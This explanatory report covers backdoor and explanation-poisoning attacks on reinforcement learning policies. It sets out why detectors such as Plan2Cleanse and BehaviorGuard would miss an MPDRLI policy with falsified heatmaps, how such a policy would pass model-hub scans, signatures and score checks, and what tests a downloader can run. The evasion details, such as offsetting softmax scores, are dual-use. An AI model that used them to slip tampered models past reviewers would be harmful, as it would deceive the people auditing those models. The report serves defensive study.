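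When the trigger is a sequence of moves by an opponent, there is no patch to reconstruct. *Plan2Cleanse* therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that tries out sequences of moves and spends more effort on the promising ones, which here are those that make the suspect policy do badly. The defender needs a simulator but not the policy's weights. The table shows the share of trials in which each method found at least one working trigger. The tasks are a race between two simulated ants, a race between two simulated humans, and a mobile phone network whose backdoor rarely responds to its trigger.

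| Method | Ant | Human | Phone network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 0.586 | 0.030 | 0.015 |
| PolicyCleanse, an earlier method | 0.595 | 0.609 | 0.121 |
| *Plan2Cleanse* | 0.946 | 0.997 | 0.735 |

The search reported no triggers in clean policies. Once the search has found a trigger, the defender can watch for similar moves and plan a safer action whenever one occurs. In the race between simulated humans, this raised the backdoored policy's win rate from 35 to 53 per cent. In the race between simulated ants, the win rate reached 31 per cent, less than the 40 per cent that PolicyCleanse achieved by retraining.

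Other methods look inside the network. Activation clustering checks whether a policy seems to choose the same action for two different reasons, one of which might be a trigger. Kiourti and colleagues found that it did not work on their agents, because there were too few poisoned states to form a separate group and a clean game agent already has several reasons for making the same move. *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024) describes a way to detect unusual neuron activity while the policy is running. The method requires the weights and some clean data. Vyas and colleagues consider this kind of analysis more promising than searching the input for triggers, though three of them also wrote the 2024 paper.

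BehaviorGuard looks at the policy's action probabilities instead. Yu and colleagues argue that a backdoor shifts these probabilities slightly even when the trigger is absent. At each step they compute a drift score:

D = ½ Σₖ ((pₖ − μₖ)/σₖ)²

Here pₖ is the probability the policy gives action k, and μₖ and σₖ are the mean and standard deviation of that probability in clean play. Suppose the clean averages for "left" and "right" are both 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A step with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45 scores 0.25, and a step with 0.8 and 0.2 scores 9. The detector combines the average score over a run with the share of steps whose scores would be rare in clean play.

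On four Atari games, BehaviorGuard ranked a backdoored case above a clean one in more than 90 per cent of pairs. It also worked against a backdoor designed to keep the rewards looking normal, scoring 1.09 on a scale where 1 means full recovery of the clean score, compared with 0.72 for SHINE and 0.64 for BIRD. Its main weakness is that it needs records of clean play, and a person who has only the suspect download has no obvious source for them.

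The largest organised effort was TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, whose final report is *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Research teams submitted programs to tell clean models from backdoored ones. For the reinforcement learning rounds, the organisers trained agents on small navigation tasks. In one, the backdoored agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, but walks into lava if it sees five lava squares in the shape of a cross. That pattern can occur naturally, so the attacker does not have to tamper with the agent's view. In another, a backdoored wheeled robot heads for an obstacle instead of its target when other moving objects flank or follow it.

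NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* supplied the training set for the August 2023 lava round, in which a known percentage of the agents carried a known trigger. NIST published a set for the robot task in October 2024.

Across all its rounds, which also covered images, text and malware, the programme produced two main approaches to detection. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has reference models for comparison. Trigger inversion (also called trigger reconstruction) takes more computation but was "arguably the most successful approach". Reese and colleagues say that completely removing a backdoor without damaging the model is still an unsolved problem. They also found "natural Trojans", weaknesses that resemble backdoors but arise by accident when a model learns a misleading shortcut.

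### Why these methods would miss a false heatmap

For *Plan2Cleanse*, a sequence of moves is a valid trigger if it leads to a low return. The search looks for the moves that maximise

E[−Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ rₜ]

where rₜ is the suspect policy's reward at step t. Suppose the worst return that the search can force on a clean policy is 15, and the worst it can force on a backdoored policy is −20. A policy that always acts like the clean one but has false heatmaps also has a worst return of 15, so the search clears it. More searching would not help, because the heatmap plays no part in the calculation.

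The same argument applies to every method that uses only states, actions and rewards. Such a method must classify two policies the same way if they always choose the same actions, however much their heatmaps differ. A repair that requires a reconstructed trigger would therefore never start.

BehaviorGuard could detect more, since action probabilities can change while the return stays the same. It might flag an MPDRLI policy if the retraining had changed how the agent plays, which Huai and colleagues did not measure. For a DQN, which has no action probabilities, the defender would first have to convert its Q-values. But an attacker can avoid detection by adding the same amount to every score of a softmax policy, which leaves the action probabilities, and therefore the drift score, the same as the original policy's at every step.

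Some false heatmaps are an exception because they rely on how the policy responds to screens that never occur in play. Suppose a policy gives actions 1 and 2 the scores 3b and b, where b is the brightness of the ball. The attacker adds 10(e − 0.5) to the score of action 1, where e is the brightness of a border pixel and is 0.5 on every real screen. When b is 1, the scores on a real screen are 3 and 1, so the policy chooses action 1. If a trigger search places a dark patch on the border, e becomes 0. The score of action 1 falls to −2, and the policy switches to action 2. If the switch reduces the agent's reward, the search will report a trigger that the attacker did not intend to plant.

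Training the policy to ignore the patch would then reduce its response to the border and might accidentally repair part of the heatmap. But the downloader would not learn from the report that the heatmaps were false. The reported problem would look like an ordinary backdoor or one of the natural weaknesses that Reese and colleagues describe. It is also unclear whether MPDRLI creates weaknesses of this kind, since Huai and colleagues did not test their policies on altered screens.

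Methods that monitor neuron activity rely on a contrast between normal activity and the activity that a trigger causes. A policy with false heatmaps works the same way in every frame, so these methods have no such contrast to detect. A defender could compare the policy's activity with that of the original, but a defender with a trusted copy of the original could simply use that copy.

Weight analysis is the most plausible candidate, because MPDRLI changes the weights. Ma and colleagues found that the sharpness of the loss (how quickly the error rises when the weights change slightly) fluctuated over a much wider range during backdoor training than during normal training, which suggests one possible sign of tampering. Nobody appears to have checked whether retraining against a heatmap has a similar effect, and a downloader does not see the training run.

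A detector that learns from examples would need to train on policies with false heatmaps. The TrojAI agents are unsuitable because the tampered ones all carry triggers, and a detector trained on them would learn to recognise the traces that triggers leave. Researchers could build a suitable collection by running Cai's code on many clean agents. They would also need agents given the same extra training without the heatmap penalty, or the detector might learn only to recognise retraining.

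## What a downloader can check on a model hub

Defences against backdoors would mostly fail to detect a policy whose only fault is a false heatmap, so the downloader has to rely on what the hub displays about the policy and on their own tests. The Hugging Face Hub is a useful example because anyone can upload to it and it hosts many agents trained with Stable-Baselines3, a widely used library of reinforcement learning algorithms.

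Searches found no total for reinforcement learning policies on the Hub. Hugging Face, the company that runs the Hub, says the Stable-Baselines3 team hosts more than 150 trained agents there. The *huggingface_sb3* page on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists 28,715 downloads in one month, around October 2025, of the add-on package that moves these agents to and from the Hub. That number counts installations of the package, not downloads of policies. The two agents whose figures appear below had only 22 and 23 downloads in a month. Liu and colleagues mention 2.6 billion downloads from Hugging Face, but that covers pretrained models of every kind.

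Many people who download a policy never make a heatmap of it. The *Hugging Face integration* documentation for skrl, another reinforcement learning library, suggests using downloaded agents as benchmarks, sources of recorded play, or starting points for further training. MPDRLI would do little harm to someone who only wanted a benchmark score.

### From upload to use

An uploader who has trained an agent with Stable-Baselines3 can publish it with one command, `package_to_hub()`. According to Hugging Face, this command saves the agent, evaluates it, writes a description called a model card, records a video of play and uploads everything together, all on the uploader's side. Another command, `push_to_hub()`, uploads a file without evaluating the agent.

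*DQN Agent playing SpaceInvadersNoFrameskip-v4*, uploaded by a user called cjfrown, is a typical model card. It lists the training settings, including one million time steps and a stack of four frames as input, and reports a mean reward of 562.00 ± 94.72, labelled "self-reported". The score on Stable-Baselines3's *QRDQN Agent playing BreakoutNoFrameskip-v4* has the same label, so even the page from the library's own team offers no independent confirmation. The metadata for *DQN Agent Playing BreakoutNoFrameskip-v4*, from another library, CleanRL, marks the score "verified: false".

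Suppose an attacker downloaded an agent like this, retrained it with MPDRLI and uploaded it again with `package_to_hub()`. The command would measure the poisoned policy's score and record a video of it playing. The attacker would not have to fake either one, because the only thing wrong with the agent is its explanations, which the page does not display.

Rerunning the evaluation would therefore confirm the score on the card. The example in Stable-Baselines3's *Integrations* plays five episodes and prints the mean and standard deviation. If single-episode scores have a standard deviation of 94.72 points, as on cjfrown's card, the average of five has a standard error of 94.72/√5, or about 42 points. A 10 per cent drop from 562 is 56 points, which could easily be chance. With 100 episodes the standard error falls to about 9.5 points and the drop would be clear, but only to someone who knew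 the original agent's score, since the attacker's card could list the lower one.

A video of the policy playing well doesn't help either, because a policy poisoned with MPDRLI also plays well. Some uploads have no video, such as the Space Invaders agent in Alterani's *spaceInvaders*, where the files are the agent itself (27.2 megabytes), some settings and a small results file.

### Scans and signatures

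The Hub scans uploaded files for malicious code. The main worry is pickle, Python's usual format for saving objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can include importing a function and running it. Opening a malicious pickle file may therefore run the attacker's program on the downloader's computer.

Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* describes two scans. One runs an open-source antivirus program, which does not cover pickle exploits. The other reads a pickle file without executing it, lists the functions the file would import and highlights suspicious ones. Hugging Face warns that this is not foolproof and leaves the final judgement to the user.

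The import scan would give the same list for a policy poisoned by MPDRLI as for the original, because MPDRLI changes only the network's weights. For one file in qgallouedec's *a2c-Acrobot-v1-2453577583*, the list includes `torch._utils._rebuild_tensor_v2`, which rebuilds an array of numbers, and `collections.OrderedDict`, which holds named items in order. A network needs these functions to load its weights, whatever their values. The Breakout agent in nsanghi's *dqn-atari-breakout-rlzoo-gpu* has the labels "Safe" and "No problematic imports detected", and a poisoned copy could receive both.

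An uploader can sign each change with a private key. Hugging Face says that this signature guarantees the file's origin but not its safety. The word "verified" beside Alterani's upload refers to the signature on the change and is not a judgement of the agent. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents, shows whether the file has changed since someone recorded the hash.

Checking a file's hash and signature helps if an outsider swaps a trusted publisher's policy for a poisoned one, because the hash no longer matches and the outsider cannot sign with the publisher's key. But in the attack that Huai and colleagues describe, the attacker is the publisher. The hash matches and the signature is valid because the publisher poisoned the file before signing it.

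### Unsafe loading in 2024 and since

Research on the Hub's security has dealt mostly with malicious code. *How to Make Hugging Face to Hug Worms*, Zhou's talk at the 2024 Black Hat Asia security conference, reviewed 33 software libraries that connect to the Hub and found 58 places where a library opened a pickle file unsafely. These were in 12 libraries (Zhou's summary says 15, but his table shows none for three of them). An attacker could exploit six of the 58 against people following Hugging Face's official instructions. One of those six was in Stable-Baselines3, and another was in mbrl-lib, a reinforcement learning library from Meta. Zhou also got malicious files past the Hub's scanner. He advised people to open downloaded models only in a sandbox, an isolated environment where malicious code can do little damage.

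He had reviewed version 2.1.0 of Stable-Baselines3, and loading has become safer since then, with one reversal. Stable-Baselines3's *Changelog* gives the sequence:

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.3.0 | March 2024 | Users must set `TRUST_REMOTE_CODE=True` to download an agent from the Hub; the library restricts most weight files to loading weights only |
| 2.3.2 | April 2024 | The team removes the weights-only restriction because it broke loading with older versions of PyTorch |
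| 2.8.0 | April 2026 | The restriction returns |

PyTorch, which Stable-Baselines3 is built on, made weights-only loading the default from version 2.6, as PyTorch's *BC-Breaking Change* announced. Some risk remains because a saved agent contains more than weights. Stable-Baselines3's *On saving and loading* says that complex objects such as custom functions still use cloudpickle, a relative of pickle. The `TRUST_REMOTE_CODE` setting makes downloaders state that they trust the source, but it does not make these objects safe. The library's instructions advise using it only with trusted publishers.

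None of these changes affects MPDRLI. Weights-only loading blocks everything except the weights, which are what the attacker has altered. A sandbox does not help either, because the false heatmap would look the same inside it.

### Malicious code and altered weights in practice

Attacks with malicious code have occurred. To show the danger of pickle, PyTorch's announcement cites an intern at ByteDance, TikTok's owner, who attacked large computing clusters. Liu and colleagues cite audits in which more than 40 per cent of externally sourced models had exploitable security vulnerabilities. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, so the figure does not mean that attackers had tampered with that many models, let alone with their weights.

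The evidence for policies poisoned to corrupt their explanations comes from the laboratory, and Huai and colleagues cite no real case. Whether one exists on a hub is an open question, and an absence of reports would not settle it. Users may notice malicious code when it steals a password or damages files, and scanners look for it automatically. A policy with false heatmaps causes no such damage, and the Hub does not scan for it.

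### Tests that could reveal a false heatmap

A downloader who wants to rely on a policy's heatmaps has four main options. The table gives rough estimates of what each one requires for a test on 100 screens.

| Test | What it needs | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a trusted copy | The original policy from a trusted publisher | 200 gradient maps, a matter of seconds | Innocent retraining also changes heatmaps |
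| Compare with independently trained agents | Several clean agents for the same game | About 225,000 weight updates per agent, unless suitable agents are already available | Clean agents may disagree with each other |
| Change the game | A version of the game that the downloader can edit | 200 runs of the network, plus programming time | Covers only the objects that the downloader thinks of changing |
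| Use unlike explanation methods | The policy's weights | About 25,700 runs of the network for perturbation maps | Methods disagree even on clean policies |

#### Comparing with a trusted copy

The Stable-Baselines3 team has published its own Pong agent, *dqn-PongNoFrameskip-v4* (2022). If a stranger offers what they say is the same agent, the downloader can compare the two sets of weights number by number. Any difference disproves the claim, and in that case the simplest response is to use the team's version.

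The comparison is harder if the uploader claims to have improved the agent, because its weights should then differ from those of the trusted copy. The downloader can run both policies on the same screens, keep the screens where they choose the same action, and calculate the top-k overlap of their gradient maps. With k set to 10 per cent of the input values, an overlap near the chance level of 10 per cent would be a reason to investigate but not proof of tampering, because innocent retraining might change the maps as much. The downloader could test this by giving the trusted copy the same amount of extra training, though that takes some of the computing power they were trying to save.

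#### Comparing with independently trained agents

Often no trusted original exists. In that case, the downloader can measure how much the maps of several clean agents overlap with each other, then check whether the suspect policy's maps overlap with theirs much less. Five clean agents make ten pairs, which give a rough normal range. The test fails if the clean agents' maps barely overlap with each other.

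Training the clean agents takes the most computation. With the settings on cjfrown's card, an agent plays 100,000 steps before it starts to learn, then updates its weights once every four steps until it reaches one million steps. That is 225,000 updates per agent, or 1,125,000 for five. Using ready-made agents would reduce the computation. CleanRL's *DQN Agent Playing PongNoFrameskip-v4* offers a Pong agent trained with different software from the Stable-Baselines3 one, and the command for training it again. A downloader who uses such agents has to check that they receive the screen in the same format and trust their publishers too.

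#### Changing the game

A downloader can test a heatmap without a second policy for comparison. Suppose a Pong heatmap is bright along the border and dark at the ball. The downloader takes 100 screens, moves the ball a short distance in each and records how often the policy changes its action. They then put the ball back and alter the border instead. If the action changes on 60 screens when the ball moves and on two when the border changes, the policy relies on the ball and the map is misleading. Recording the Q-values also helps, because they can shift without changing which action has the highest value.

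Atrey and colleagues edited games to test what people had inferred from clean saliency maps, and measured how the brightness of the map changed. A downloader looking for a poisoned policy should instead measure how the policy's behaviour changes, because the attacker may have corrupted the map on edited screens too.

This test would be hard for an attacker to defeat. To pass it with a map that leaves out the ball, the policy would have to stop responding to the ball, and it would then play Pong badly. But the test only covers inputs that the downloader thinks to change. Someone who has never thought of hint pixels at the top of the screen will not change them, and a heatmap is most useful for drawing attention to such unexpected inputs.

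The downloader also needs a game they can edit, which Toybox provides for some Atari games. For a policy that recommends treatment to doctors, the equivalent would be changing one item in a patient's record, which might be difficult to do without producing a record that no real patient could have.

#### Using unlike explanation methods

The attacker has to choose which kind of map to corrupt, so another kind may still be accurate. The variation that adds the least computation is to rank the gradients by absolute value as well as by signed value. It adds almost none, and it would expose any pixels that MPDRLI hid only by reversing the sign of their gradients.

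Perturbation maps are a better comparison because they do not use derivatives. Greydanus and colleagues used 256 blurred frames per map, so mapping 100 screens takes 25,700 runs of the network, including one for each original frame. At the speed Xing and colleagues measured on a driving policy, 100 maps would take under two minutes. Corrupting these maps as well would take an attacker far more computation, because the retraining would have to include blurred copies of many screens.

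The two kinds of map often disagree even without an attack, so the downloader should first measure how much they disagree on a trusted agent. Agreement doesn't prove that the policy is clean, because adding the same amount to every score of a softmax policy can distort both kinds of map. The downloader can avoid this distortion by mapping the action probabilities instead of the scores.

It makes sense to start by comparing several kinds of map, which need only the downloaded file, and then change the game to test any object on which the maps disagree. The other comparisons are worth doing mainly when suitable agents already exist. It is not known how often any of these tests would expose an MPDRLI policy.

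### Definitions in NIST's taxonomy and the EU AI Act

Official definitions of model poisoning mainly cover attacks that change what a model does. In its 2025 taxonomy, NIST describes model poisoning as an attack by an adversary who controls the model and its parameters. MPDRLI fits that description, and its attacker matches one of NIST's examples of "gray-box" knowledge, someone who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data.

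MPDRLI's harm fits NIST's taxonomy less well than its method does. NIST sorts attacks by whether they aim to disrupt a service, violate a system's integrity or compromise privacy. MPDRLI does not interrupt the policy or leak information, which leaves integrity. NIST defines an integrity violation as interference that makes a system "misperform against its intended objectives" and produce predictions that suit the attacker. Corrupted explanations could count as misperformance if explaining decisions is one of the system's objectives, but the policy's actions, which correspond to predictions, stay nearly the same. Read literally, the definition does not cover MPDRLI's harm, even though the attack uses the method of model poisoning. The taxonomy would clearly cover MPDRLI if the definition mentioned explanations as well as predictions.

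Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their "use, outputs or performance". It also calls for measures, where appropriate, against the manipulation of "pre-trained components used in training", which it calls model poisoning. These quotations follow the original wording, as reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*.

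An Atari agent is not a high-risk system, but a policy that recommends medical treatment might be part of one. If the system shows doctors a heatmap next to each recommendation, the heatmap is arguably one of its outputs, so corrupting it would fall under the general requirement. The case is weaker if only the developers see the heatmaps, during testing. The label "model poisoning" fits poorly when the developer uses a finished policy without further training, because such a policy is not obviously a component "used in training". But the article's list of threats also includes "model flaws", which might cover it. These are interpretations of the text, and a court or regulator could disagree.

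The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported that an amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, gives the new dates. Systems for uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, must comply from 2 December 2027. Systems covered by the product legislation in Annex I, which includes medical devices and machinery, have until 2 August 2028.
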